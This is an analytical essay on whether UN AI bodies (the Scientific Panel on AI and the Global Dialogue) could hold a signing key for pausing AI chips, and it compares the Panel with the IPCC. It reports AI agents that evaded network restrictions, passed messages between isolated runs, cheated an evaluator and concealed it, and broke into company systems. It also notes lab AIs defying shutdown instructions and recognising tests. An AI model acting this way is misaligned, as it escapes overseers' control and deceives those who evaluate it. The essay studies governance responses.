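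The UN can avoid this by appointing members early. At the meeting that appointed the Panel, the Assembly also filled two seats on the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN bodies, for terms starting on 1 January 2027. About a third of a key holder's members could be replaced each year, with new members appointed just as far ahead and a rule that outgoing members stay until their successors arrive. The resolution has no such rule for the Panel, and it doesn't provide for filling a seat if a member resigns or dies.

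A common end date would also encourage governments to wait out a pause. A two-year pause that began in February 2028 would be half over when all the members' terms expired. A government that wanted its chips back could press for a friendlier list of new members instead of persuading the current ones, and the new members might sign in their first week.

The resolution doesn't say whether members may serve again. Allowing it would give those who hope for a second term a reason not to annoy whoever draws up the next list, while forbidding it would make the key holder lose all its experienced members every three years. A single term of perhaps six or nine years, with staggered end dates, would largely solve both problems, although it would make a bad appointee harder to remove.

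### Who could remove a member?

It isn't clear who could remove a Panel member now. The resolution has no procedure for dismissing a member who breaks the rules, stops taking part or becomes too ill to serve. According to the Panel's report, members have the status of UN "experts on mission", and the UN's general regulations for such experts cover their conduct and accountability. They presumably give the UN some way to deal with serious misconduct, but the report doesn't cover who would decide a case or what would happen to the seat.

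This gap is part of a broader lack of detailed rules for the Panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. He points out that a plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, including its conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the Panel's Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs have to write the Panel's from scratch. On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on procedures and make them public. The Panel doesn't seem to have published any rules of procedure or conflict-of-interest policy since.

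Writing their own rules may help scientists stay independent. But key holders who wrote their own rules would decide what counts as misconduct and how they could be dismissed. Someone else would have to write those rules, preferably not the person who picks the members.

### The Secretary-General's list

The Secretary-General gives the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats. The Assembly voted on them as a single list in February, so governments couldn't reject just one nominee. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, but it abstained on the whole list. Its delegate said he managed a leading state-owned bank. That overstates his post, since the UN's page lists him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" there, but a conflict of interest was a reasonable concern.

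Regions, disciplines and genders are easier to balance with a single list than with separate contests, but a single list also gives one official a great deal of influence over who would hold a key. States choose members of the International Narcotics Control Board by contested election. That method would spread the influence more widely, though probably with more bargaining between governments.

Guterres's successor will serve a five-year term from 1 January 2027, according to Malay Mail's *How the next UN secretary‑general will be chosen* (2026), and will therefore probably choose the next Panel if the Assembly decides to keep it. The Assembly elects the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. The five include the United States and China, which the Panel estimates have 75 and 15 per cent respectively of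 the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. If the Secretary-General chose the key holders, either country could veto a candidate for Secretary-General who seemed likely to choose strict ones.

The current race for secretary-general shows another weakness. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on anyone, and some diplomats were speculating about a caretaker. Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026) points out that the UN Charter does not say what happens if the Council cannot agree. The Panel can keep working because its members have another two years to serve. But if a key holder's seats fell vacant during such a deadlock, it might be unclear who had the authority to propose replacements, while chips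 would still need signatures.

### Protection from instructions

Despite these faults, the method protects members from government orders better than direct appointment by governments would. Diplomats take instructions as part of the job, and their governments can recall them if they disobey. If a key holder's members were ambassadors, a phone call from a government might be enough to change a vote. Each Panel member, by contrast, has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments may nominate candidates, but they don't own seats, and the resolution gives no state the power to dismiss a member.

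Governments had fought over this protection. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a larger role for governments in nominating experts and some guidance over how the Panel ran, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The opponents largely won, and anyone designing a key holder would do well to keep the limits on government influence that they secured.

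The promise gives members less protection from pressure that stops short of an order. Panel members are unpaid, so they need another source of income, and an employer or a government that funds research can show its displeasure without giving an instruction. A member who lives abroad may face pressure from two governments. This matters little when the worst outcome is a more cautious paragraph in a report, but the pressure would be far greater if a vote could idle most of the world's AI hardware. Key holders should therefore receive a full-time salary and give up their other jobs, as judges usually do.

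### The Dialogue has nobody to hold a key

None of these repairs could apply to the Dialogue, because it has no members to select, pay or dismiss. Its two Co-Chairs, who change every year, would be the closest thing to a key holder. For the first Dialogue they came from El Salvador and Estonia, and El Salvador's UN representative spoke for both in the Assembly. If the Co-Chairs were given a key, two governments would in practice hold it for about a year, and then someone would have to transfer it safely to the next two.

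## What did the two bodies do in 2026, and with what resources?

The two bodies' record in 2026 is better evidence than their mandates and membership of how fast they work and what they do when something goes wrong. The Panel wrote a broad report in four months, and then a shorter brief on a serious incident with AI agents within ten weeks of learning about it. That is quick for a UN body, but nine or ten of Buterin's weekly signatures would have fallen due before the brief appeared. The Dialogue met for two days, and its Co-Chairs wrote a summary.

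### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Co-Chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript.

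The Panel held sixty online meetings in about three months, or four or five a week. Many were probably calls among a few members, but the Panel has shown it can meet more often than a weekly signature would require. It is less clear whether unpaid members could keep up that pace for years.

The web summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual flourishing and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. The Panel had to cover them in about 40 pages. That range is appropriate for a report to 193 governments, but most of it has little bearing on whether to stop the chips.

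### What did the members agree on?

The members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and don't expect anyone to endorse every point in it. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on", but the written description is probably more reliable. The Panel doesn't mention a vote or name any member who disagreed with a particular finding.

Ressa also said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the report cautious, so readers can treat its warnings as a minimum. Consensus would work badly for a key holder, because the findings that matter most in an emergency are likely to be the contested ones. A holder that needed consensus to refuse would let the chips run until its most sceptical members gave way, and one that needed consensus to sign would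 stop them at the first serious dispute.

Ressa's account is more encouraging about national differences. She had expected them to be the hardest part, but she reports that members from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. This is some evidence that scientists from rival countries can work together on AI risk, though it is weaker evidence about how they would behave if their conclusions could lead to their own countries' data centres being switched off.

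### AI agents and the evidence dilemma

The Panel's strongest warnings concern AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little human help. The members write that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, and may then produce misleading results.

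Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model is safe because government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The public therefore relies largely on developers' goodwill.

AI also moves quickly compared with the Panel. The members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the faster rate, that length would have doubled once between the Panel's first meeting and its report. The report's figures run only to May, and Ressa said in July that May "already feels like a while ago".

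The members call the resulting evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest tests that are harder to memorise, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after a model's release. These would shorten the delay between a danger and the evidence for it, but they wouldn't settle how much evidence justifies a halt.

At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the other Co-Chair, sensibly advised governments to look for decisions that hold up whether progress stalls or accelerates, since nobody knows which it will do. With Buterin's lock, neither choice holds up in both cases. Pausing wastes a great deal of money if progress is about to stall, and signing again may be dangerous if it is about to accelerate.

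### Compute, verification, shutdown and pausing

The *Preliminary Report* has passages on compute, verification and shutdown, but none describes anything like a signing key. It does not propose pausing AI development or controlling chips.

The Panel's members treat compute mainly as something that most countries lack. They point out that a single firm has at least 80 per cent of the world market at some steps of the supply chain, and name ASML for the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and NVIDIA for designing them. The Panel discusses this concentration as a problem of market power, although someone planning a hardware lock would also see three convenient places to install it.

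The Panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which it thinks wider access to compute would reduce. This passage is the closest to Buterin's idea and weighs somewhat against it. But the Panel is referring to countries that depend on foreign suppliers, and Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures couldn't single out one country.

The members use "AI verification" to mean assessing whether an AI system works as intended, which they call an open challenge. A compute pause would need different verification, such as checking where the chips are and whether they are running. The members also note that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification. They don't propose an inspector for either purpose.

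The Panel's report mentions shutdown because some models resist it. That could be an argument for a hardware lock, which wouldn't depend on the model complying, but the Panel doesn't make this argument or discuss who should be able to turn off a data centre. The nearest thing to a pause in the report is a remark that some developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds.

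In section 3.7, on management, governance and reliability, the Panel's members count more than 40 types of governance instrument, which they find fragmented, concentrated inside companies and rarely tested for real-world effect. They write that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with softer tools such as technical standards and voluntary commitments. They also want a more sustained forum for discussion among AI developers, governments and scientists. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for this, which is the closest the Panel comes to endorsing an institution.

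These passages come close to advice. Elsewhere the members write that action is needed on AI agents, and that governments most urgently need to shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. The rule against prescription evidently lets them suggest a general direction but not choose a particular measure, such as a pause.

Reporters at the launch tested this rule several times. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, and Ressa said "the prescribing" would happen at the Dialogue the following week. Bengio added that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

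His argument is a serious objection to giving the Panel a key. If recommendations would damage the Panel's science, a key would presumably damage it much more, because governments can reject a recommendation but a refusal to sign would stop their chips. Every new finding about dangerous models would look like preparation for a shutdown, and companies would have a strong reason to withhold information from the members.

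Section 4.2 of the report, on the scope of the mandate, again excludes military AI. The Panel also applies this exclusion to chemical and biological misuse where such misuse concerns the military domain. A key holder bound by the same limit might therefore have to ignore part of a weapons threat. The Panel then says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It probably means more scientific work, since it has just listed possible briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

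### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 but did not produce the prescriptions that Ressa had predicted. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, research and elsewhere.

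The turnout of 163 delegations was impressive for a first meeting, but it left little time for bargaining. If all of them had spoken during, say, twelve hours of plenary, each would have had less than four and a half minutes. Governments can use a meeting of this kind to identify concerns that many of them share, but not to negotiate the terms on which the world's data centres might be shut down.

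Guterres asked for a global governance mechanism at the opening, and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially for children. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) also reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The Panel presented its report at the conference.

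According to CADE, the Co-Chairs' summary records growing agreement on narrowing the gaps between countries, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. It also reports calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, particularly for developing countries. CADE does not list compute controls or verification among the summary's themes.

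Apparently nobody proposed a pause to the participants, so this doesn't show that they would oppose one. But many governments came to Geneva to ask for more computing power. They would be hard to win over to a scheme that took most of it away, even for a year, unless persuaded that the danger was real and close.

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, argues that the polite agreement in Geneva hid the lack of a shared aim for AI. In his view, governments can't decide whether to speed AI up, restrain it or spread it more widely. The internet's architects gave it one guiding aim, to let networks connect to each other, though democracies and autocracies have fought bitterly over privacy and censorship online. He also noticed that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, a group that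 works on rights and technology, told him that AI summits and the Dialogue had created few lasting mechanisms for collective action.

A pause probably depends less on a shared aim than Komaitis's argument implies. Governments could disagree completely about what AI is for and still agree that they don't want to lose control of it. But they would have to agree on when that danger was serious enough to justify a pause, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

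Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". She was speaking at AI for Good, a separate UN summit held in Geneva that week. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports her remark, along with complaints about a new UN advisory commission on AI that has seats for executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but none for civil society. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the Panel, signed an open letter against this arrangement.

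The Dialogue had a better reputation for openness. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, called it a milestone in Global Dispatches' *The UN Just Held Its First-Ever AI Governance Meeting*. The programme stressed the part played by developing countries, civil society and academics, whom other AI meetings often leave out. Melamed is sympathetic to the UN, but the attendance figures support her. Wide participation is a strength in a forum, but it doesn't help 3,000 people reach a decision quickly.

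### The Panel's response to a real incident

Security incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents began before the Panel published its report. Between May and July 2026, agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

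This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September. The Panel did no inspections itself and relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems.

The brief's timing is a fair measure of the Panel's speed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, and METR published its investigation on 26 August.

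| Period | Days | Weekly signatures due in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From the Panel's first meeting to its *Preliminary Report* | 120 | 17 or 18 |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure to the brief | 67 | 9 or 10 |
| From METR's investigation to the brief | 26 | 3 or 4 |

The Panel's 40 scientists published their assessment less than four weeks after an outside investigation, which is fast. The Panel saved time by releasing an "advance unedited version", and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. The resolution is ambiguous about whether the Panel may publish between its annual reports, but the brief largely settles that it may. None of the subjects the Panel had suggested for briefs in July was a security incident, so it was willing to change its plans when something urgent happened.

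A key holder would still have needed to decide much sooner, because the next signature would have been due within a week of the disclosure. It would have had two companies' statements to go on and no independent account of what the agents had done. It is perhaps more useful to ask whether the brief, once it arrived, would have been enough for the holder to decide what to do.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for a loss of control: an agent with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's members found basic cybersecurity failures, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals,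 knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing.

These findings seem to make a fairly strong case for refusing the next signature. But people did stop the agents, and the Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It says only that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans will keep control of more capable agents. Buterin's later list of triggers includes signs that people are losing control of the technology. Reasonable key holders could read the brief and disagree about whether this trigger had occurred.

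The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but made no recommendation. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure can spread across borders. This is strong language for a scientific body, since "collective security" at the UN usually refers to joint action by states against threats to peace. A government that wanted stronger international controls could quote it.

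Several members were careful about their tone on the day of the launch. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joëlle Barral, who works for Google DeepMind, said "investing in fear is not that helpful" when asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and acknowledged that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. This is a good way to keep the Panel credible, but a decision to stop the chips would nearly always rest on extrapolation.

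Led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, 22 countries responded the same day by declaring that AI must remain under human direction and control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed their initiative. He drew attention to a call to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

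Twenty-two countries are only about one in nine UN members, and exploring an institution falls well short of founding one. Still, their proposal goes further than anything CADE lists from the Geneva summary two months earlier, which suggests that one well-documented incident may do more to prompt governments to act than a general report does. The institution they describe would convene states and enable checks, but they do not mention an off switch.

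The Panel doesn't seem to have issued another brief since September. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. CADE says the Co-Chairs' summary sets the direction for that meeting. Little else about the preparations seems to be public.

### Borrowed staff and donated money

The Panel did all this with a small secretariat. Its report names 21 people, most of whom work in other parts of the UN system:

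| Role | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications | 9 | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

The list doesn't show how many of them work for the Panel full time, and the rapporteurs probably have other duties. To protect the Panel's independence, the three editors answer to its members on content and to their university only on administrative matters. A key holder would need a similar rule for its technical staff, since an employee who took orders from someone else might sign, or fail to sign, against the members' wishes.

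Holding a signing key would also require staff the Panel doesn't have, to guard the key, run the signing equipment, test the backups and be on call at weekends. None of the roles on the list involves securing a system that must never fail, and a panel that writes reports wouldn't normally need such a role.

Donors partly fund the Panel. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, for cash and services, and writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these contributions. The secretariat doesn't give the amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether any one donor could stop the work by withdrawing.

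There is no sign that the donors influenced the report, and a scientific body could have much worse sponsors. If one of them stopped giving, the Panel might publish fewer briefs. The same dependence on a few donors would be dangerous for a key holder. If the money ran out and nobody was left to sign, the chips would stop, so a few donors could start a worldwide pause by ending their gifts. During a deliberate pause, they could threaten to withdraw funding unless the holder resumed signing.

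The UN's regular budget would not be a safe alternative, because member states don't always pay their contributions in full or on time. Guterres complained at the July launch that the rules made this worse. If the Assembly approved a budget of $100 million, but members paid only $80 million and the UN spent all of it, the UN still had to return the "unspent" $20 million it had never received. On 30 June the Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN would return unspent funds only when it had the cash.

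The change should ease the shortage, but it doesn't make anyone pay. A large contributor could still pressure a key holder by paying late. A fee on every chip sold would be more reliable, though it would give the holder a financial interest in more chips being sold. A better option would probably be an endowment, raised before the first locked chip went on sale and large enough to pay the staff through a pause of several years.

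## Did the IPCC ever grow from adviser into authority?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, but it has never gained the power to make decisions for them. People often call the UN's Scientific Panel on AI an "IPCC for AI". If the comparison is accurate, the AI panel may become very influential but is unlikely to gradually become a body that could hold a signing key. The IPCC came closest to authority when governments made its methods for counting greenhouse gases compulsory, but even then they kept the final say.

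### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC. Its members are countries rather than scientists, and any country in the UN or the WMO may take part. In *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC (2013) defines its role as assessing the scientific basis of human-caused climate change, its potential impacts and the options for responding. Its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", which is similar to the AI Panel's rule against prescription.

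Governments meet in plenary to decide which reports the IPCC will write, and they agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Scientists write the reports. Under an appendix to the principles (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations suggest candidates, and elected bureaus choose most authors from those lists. A bureau may also pick experts whom nobody suggested but whose publications are well known. The authors are unpaid, and the current cycle has 664 of them, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*.

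Like the Panel's members, IPCC authors assess existing research. Other experts normally review their first draft for eight weeks, then governments and experts review a revised draft for at least eight more. Buterin's scheme would require about sixteen weekly signatures during those two reviews alone.

The last stage is the most political. Governments "accept" the full report, which means they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't discussed every line. They "approve" the much shorter summary for policymakers, discussing and agreeing on it line by line. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of these sessions, helps explain why diplomats argue over single words. The summary is the IPCC's most widely circulated product, and its sentences and figures appear in ministers' speeches, press coverage and later negotiations.

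An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, so 260 to 364 weekly signatures would be due between one set of reports and the next.

### Three treaties and no new powers

IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Governments kept the power to make decisions in each of those agreements. The first was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, whose main decision-making body is the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the governments that have joined.

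The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) committed developed countries to cutting their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Governments negotiated a limit for each country and listed the limits in an annex that only they could amend. The IPCC helped determine how countries counted their emissions, but not how much they had to cut.

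The IPCC's influence was probably greatest in the Paris Agreement of 2015, because its findings contributed to the goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Three years later the IPCC published a special report on that goal. Governments approved the report's summary line by line, as IPCC procedures require, but then disagreed about how much political weight to give it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a reporting service on UN talks, recalls that at the UN climate conference in Katowice they could not agree whether to "welcome" the report or merely "note" it.

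The IPCC has become a more important adviser. International courts have cited its reports, and the Conference of the Parties can formally ask it for technical papers. But it has not acquired powers in nearly four decades, despite its fame and a series of treaties in its field. Governments could have given it some, and one case can't prove that advisory bodies never acquire them. Still, anyone who expects the Panel to become a key holder should be able to explain why it would develop differently.

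### A method that became compulsory

The best counterexample is the IPCC's guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories. An inventory is a country's account of the gases it emits and absorbs in a year. Governments can't measure every source directly, so they estimate. In the simplest method, a government multiplies an activity by an emission factor. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal, and each tonne releases about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A common method is useful because a government that could choose any factor could make its emissions look smaller.

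An IPCC task force prepares the guidelines. Governments then accept them as a whole and go through only the overview chapter section by section. They scrutinize the guidelines less than a summary for policymakers, even though countries may later have to follow the guidelines, unlike a summary. This is probably because the guidelines bind nobody until governments make a second decision under a treaty.

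The Kyoto Protocol required countries to use methods "accepted by" the IPCC and "agreed upon by" the Conference of the Parties. On paper this was a little like a 2-of-2 rule with the IPCC holding one key, but the IPCC's acceptance was hardly an independent check because largely the same governments sat in both bodies.

The parties could also revise the methods later, drawing on the IPCC's work among other sources. Any revision would apply only to targets that governments adopted afterwards, so a new method could not put a country in breach of an existing promise.

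The Paris Agreement extends the obligation to far more countries. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) require each party to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. Later versions become compulsory only if the parties agree. The IPCC completed a supplement on wetlands in 2013, but the UNFCCC (2013) only encouraged developed countries to use it, and the 2018 rules only encourage all parties to do so. The IPCC produced the guidelines and the supplement in much the same way, but governments made only the guidelines binding.

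The parties kept the same control over the numbers that convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. A gas's "global warming potential" is the warming a tonne of it causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The parties must use values from the IPCC's fifth assessment report, or from a later one if they agree to it. Suppose new research raised the value for methane from 28 to 30. A country that emitted a million tonnes of methane would have to report another 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but only after the parties had agreed to use the new value.

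The rules also give countries discretion. A country may use its own methods if they suit its circumstances better and are consistent with the guidelines, and if it explains them. Developing countries decide for themselves whether they need the flexibility that some rules offer, and the expert reviewers may not question that decision. The least developed countries and small island states can choose whether to report. The system is meant to be "non-punitive", so a government that counts its emissions badly can expect criticism from reviewers but not a penalty.

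It also took a long time. From 2015, nine years after the 2006 guidelines, developed countries had to follow reporting rules based on them. For most other countries it took eighteen years, since the first reports under the Paris rules were due by the end of 2024.

So a technical method gained legal force without giving power to the experts who wrote it. A treaty on AI compute could do the same, for example by requiring countries to measure compute with the Panel's method. But governments can apply a counting method themselves once it is written, whereas someone holding a signing key must review new evidence every week and decide whether to sign.

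A treaty could also set a method for deciding when some of Buterin's triggers for a halt have been met, for instance by defining how big a jump in unemployment would count. Signs that people are losing control of AI would still require judgment.

### How alike are the two panels?

The name "IPCC for AI" is fair as a description of the work. As institutions, the two panels differ in nearly everything that would matter for a key:

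| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who picks the scientists | Elected bureaus, mostly from nominations | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Approval by governments | Line by line for summaries | None |
| Main reports | Every five to seven years | Every year, plus briefs |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions from governments | Voluntary contributions from governments and a private fund, plus staff from UN bodies |
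| Treaty attached | The 1992 convention, with Kyoto and Paris | None |

The Panel works much faster than the IPCC. It published its brief on the OpenAI incidents within ten weeks of the first disclosure, when an IPCC report would still have been out for review. But no treaty body is set up to act on the Panel's findings. The IPCC's inventory guidelines became compulsory because governments could require them under an existing convention, whereas the Panel reports to a Dialogue that makes no binding decisions.

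Government approval is a more complicated difference between the IPCC and the Panel. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck calls it a key element of the IPCC's perceived success because it makes states active participants and gives them a sense of ownership. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate approved. Governments don't approve the Panel's findings, so any government can reject one without reversing an earlier approval.

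Several people who wrote about the Panel's design noticed this gap. Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a council of 40 states in which 14 would have needed to object to block a report, whereas a handful can delay one under the IPCC's practice of seeking consensus. Oweke complained that governments write the IPCC's rules of procedure but not the Panel's.

Both were trying to give governments a larger stake in a body that writes reports. A similar stake in a key holder would make governments more likely to tolerate a pause, if they felt that they owned the decision, but it would also give them more chances to prevent one.

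### How secure is an adviser without powers?

The IPCC has no power to give orders, but it still had a very difficult 2026. On 7 January President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among non-UN organisations. Under the IPCC's own procedures, its members are the countries that belong to the UN or the WMO, so the United States arguably remains a member despite the order.

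In practice, the withdrawal means no American delegates or money. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reports that the delegates had already stayed away from a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025. The money may matter more. Reuters calls the United States the IPCC's biggest funder, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reports that the IPCC's trust fund depends entirely on voluntary contributions from governments.

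Trump's list doesn't include the AI Panel, whose members had not yet been appointed, but it includes the United Nations University, which supplied the three people who helped edit the Panel's first report.

The governments that stayed in the IPCC have meanwhile spent nearly three years arguing about when its next three main reports should come out. European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three published before the end of the "global stocktake", a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that governments will complete in late 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want at least some of them to come later. In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding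 crisis".

Some of the arguments for a later date are reasonable. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Scientists in poorer countries can find it hard to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) adds that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Two of the three reports would miss that phase under either of the two fastest schedules discussed in Addis Ababa, though ministers could still use them in November.

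Others see obstruction. A veteran of more than thirty years of IPCC work argues in bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) that several governments are using the consensus rules to delay the science until after decisions are made. Their motives are hard to prove and probably differ between countries. But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia thought the earlier date could work if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. This suggests that inclusion and speed are easier to combine than the deadlock makes it seem.

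The budget had become tied to the timetable well before October. In March, Saudi Arabia warned that delaying a decision on the timetable could leave the budget unapproved, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports. Governments agreed on a budget for 2027 at an online session that ended on 4 December, less than four weeks before the money problem would have become acute. They postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

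Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the IPCC's physical science group, calling the IPCC's own announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026) reports that governments had also postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on.

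The scientists have been more dependable than the diplomats. After Addis Ababa, nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter promising to carry on. That is admirable, but a key holder couldn't rely on such goodwill for long.

Attendance would be another problem. Only 89 member countries sent delegates to the October 2025 session in Lima, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). If a key holder had 195 members and needed half of them present to sign, it could not have signed with that turnout, and the chips would have stopped.

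### Would holding a key cost scientists their credibility?

Bengio's worry about politicising the Panel's evidence is part of a more general argument. Governments tolerate unwelcome findings partly because the findings don't commit them to anything. If a finding could shut down data centres, every government with a lot of chips would have a reason to influence who wrote it and when it came out. Even if the scientists resisted that pressure, outsiders couldn't be sure they had, and would trust the findings less.

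The IPCC's history mostly supports this. Governments fight hardest over the parts of its work that come closest to decisions, such as the wording of summaries and the timing of publication before a stocktake. They would probably put much more pressure on a body whose refusal to sign would have immediate effects.

Governments put the IPCC under pressure even though it has no such power, so staying out of decisions doesn't fully protect scientists. That isn't reason enough to give them a key, because a late signature would do immediate damage. The IPCC has survived six failed meetings partly because a late report does no immediate damage to anyone.

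A better reply is that a signer needs credibility. Companies and governments would be trusting it with some of their most valuable equipment, and they would attack almost any decision to stop the chips. Forty respected scientists from 37 countries would be harder to dismiss than a committee of unknown officials. Their reputation is in a sense wasted if they may never take part in the most important decision about AI.

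This reply has some merit, but it conflates two kinds of trust. People trust the IPCC to describe the evidence accurately. They would have to trust a key holder to judge when uncertain evidence justifies stopping the chips, and scientists have no special authority on how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a year without most of the world's AI. A panel that stopped the chips over a false alarm would also find it harder to get its next report taken seriously, and the world could lose it as both an adviser and a signer.

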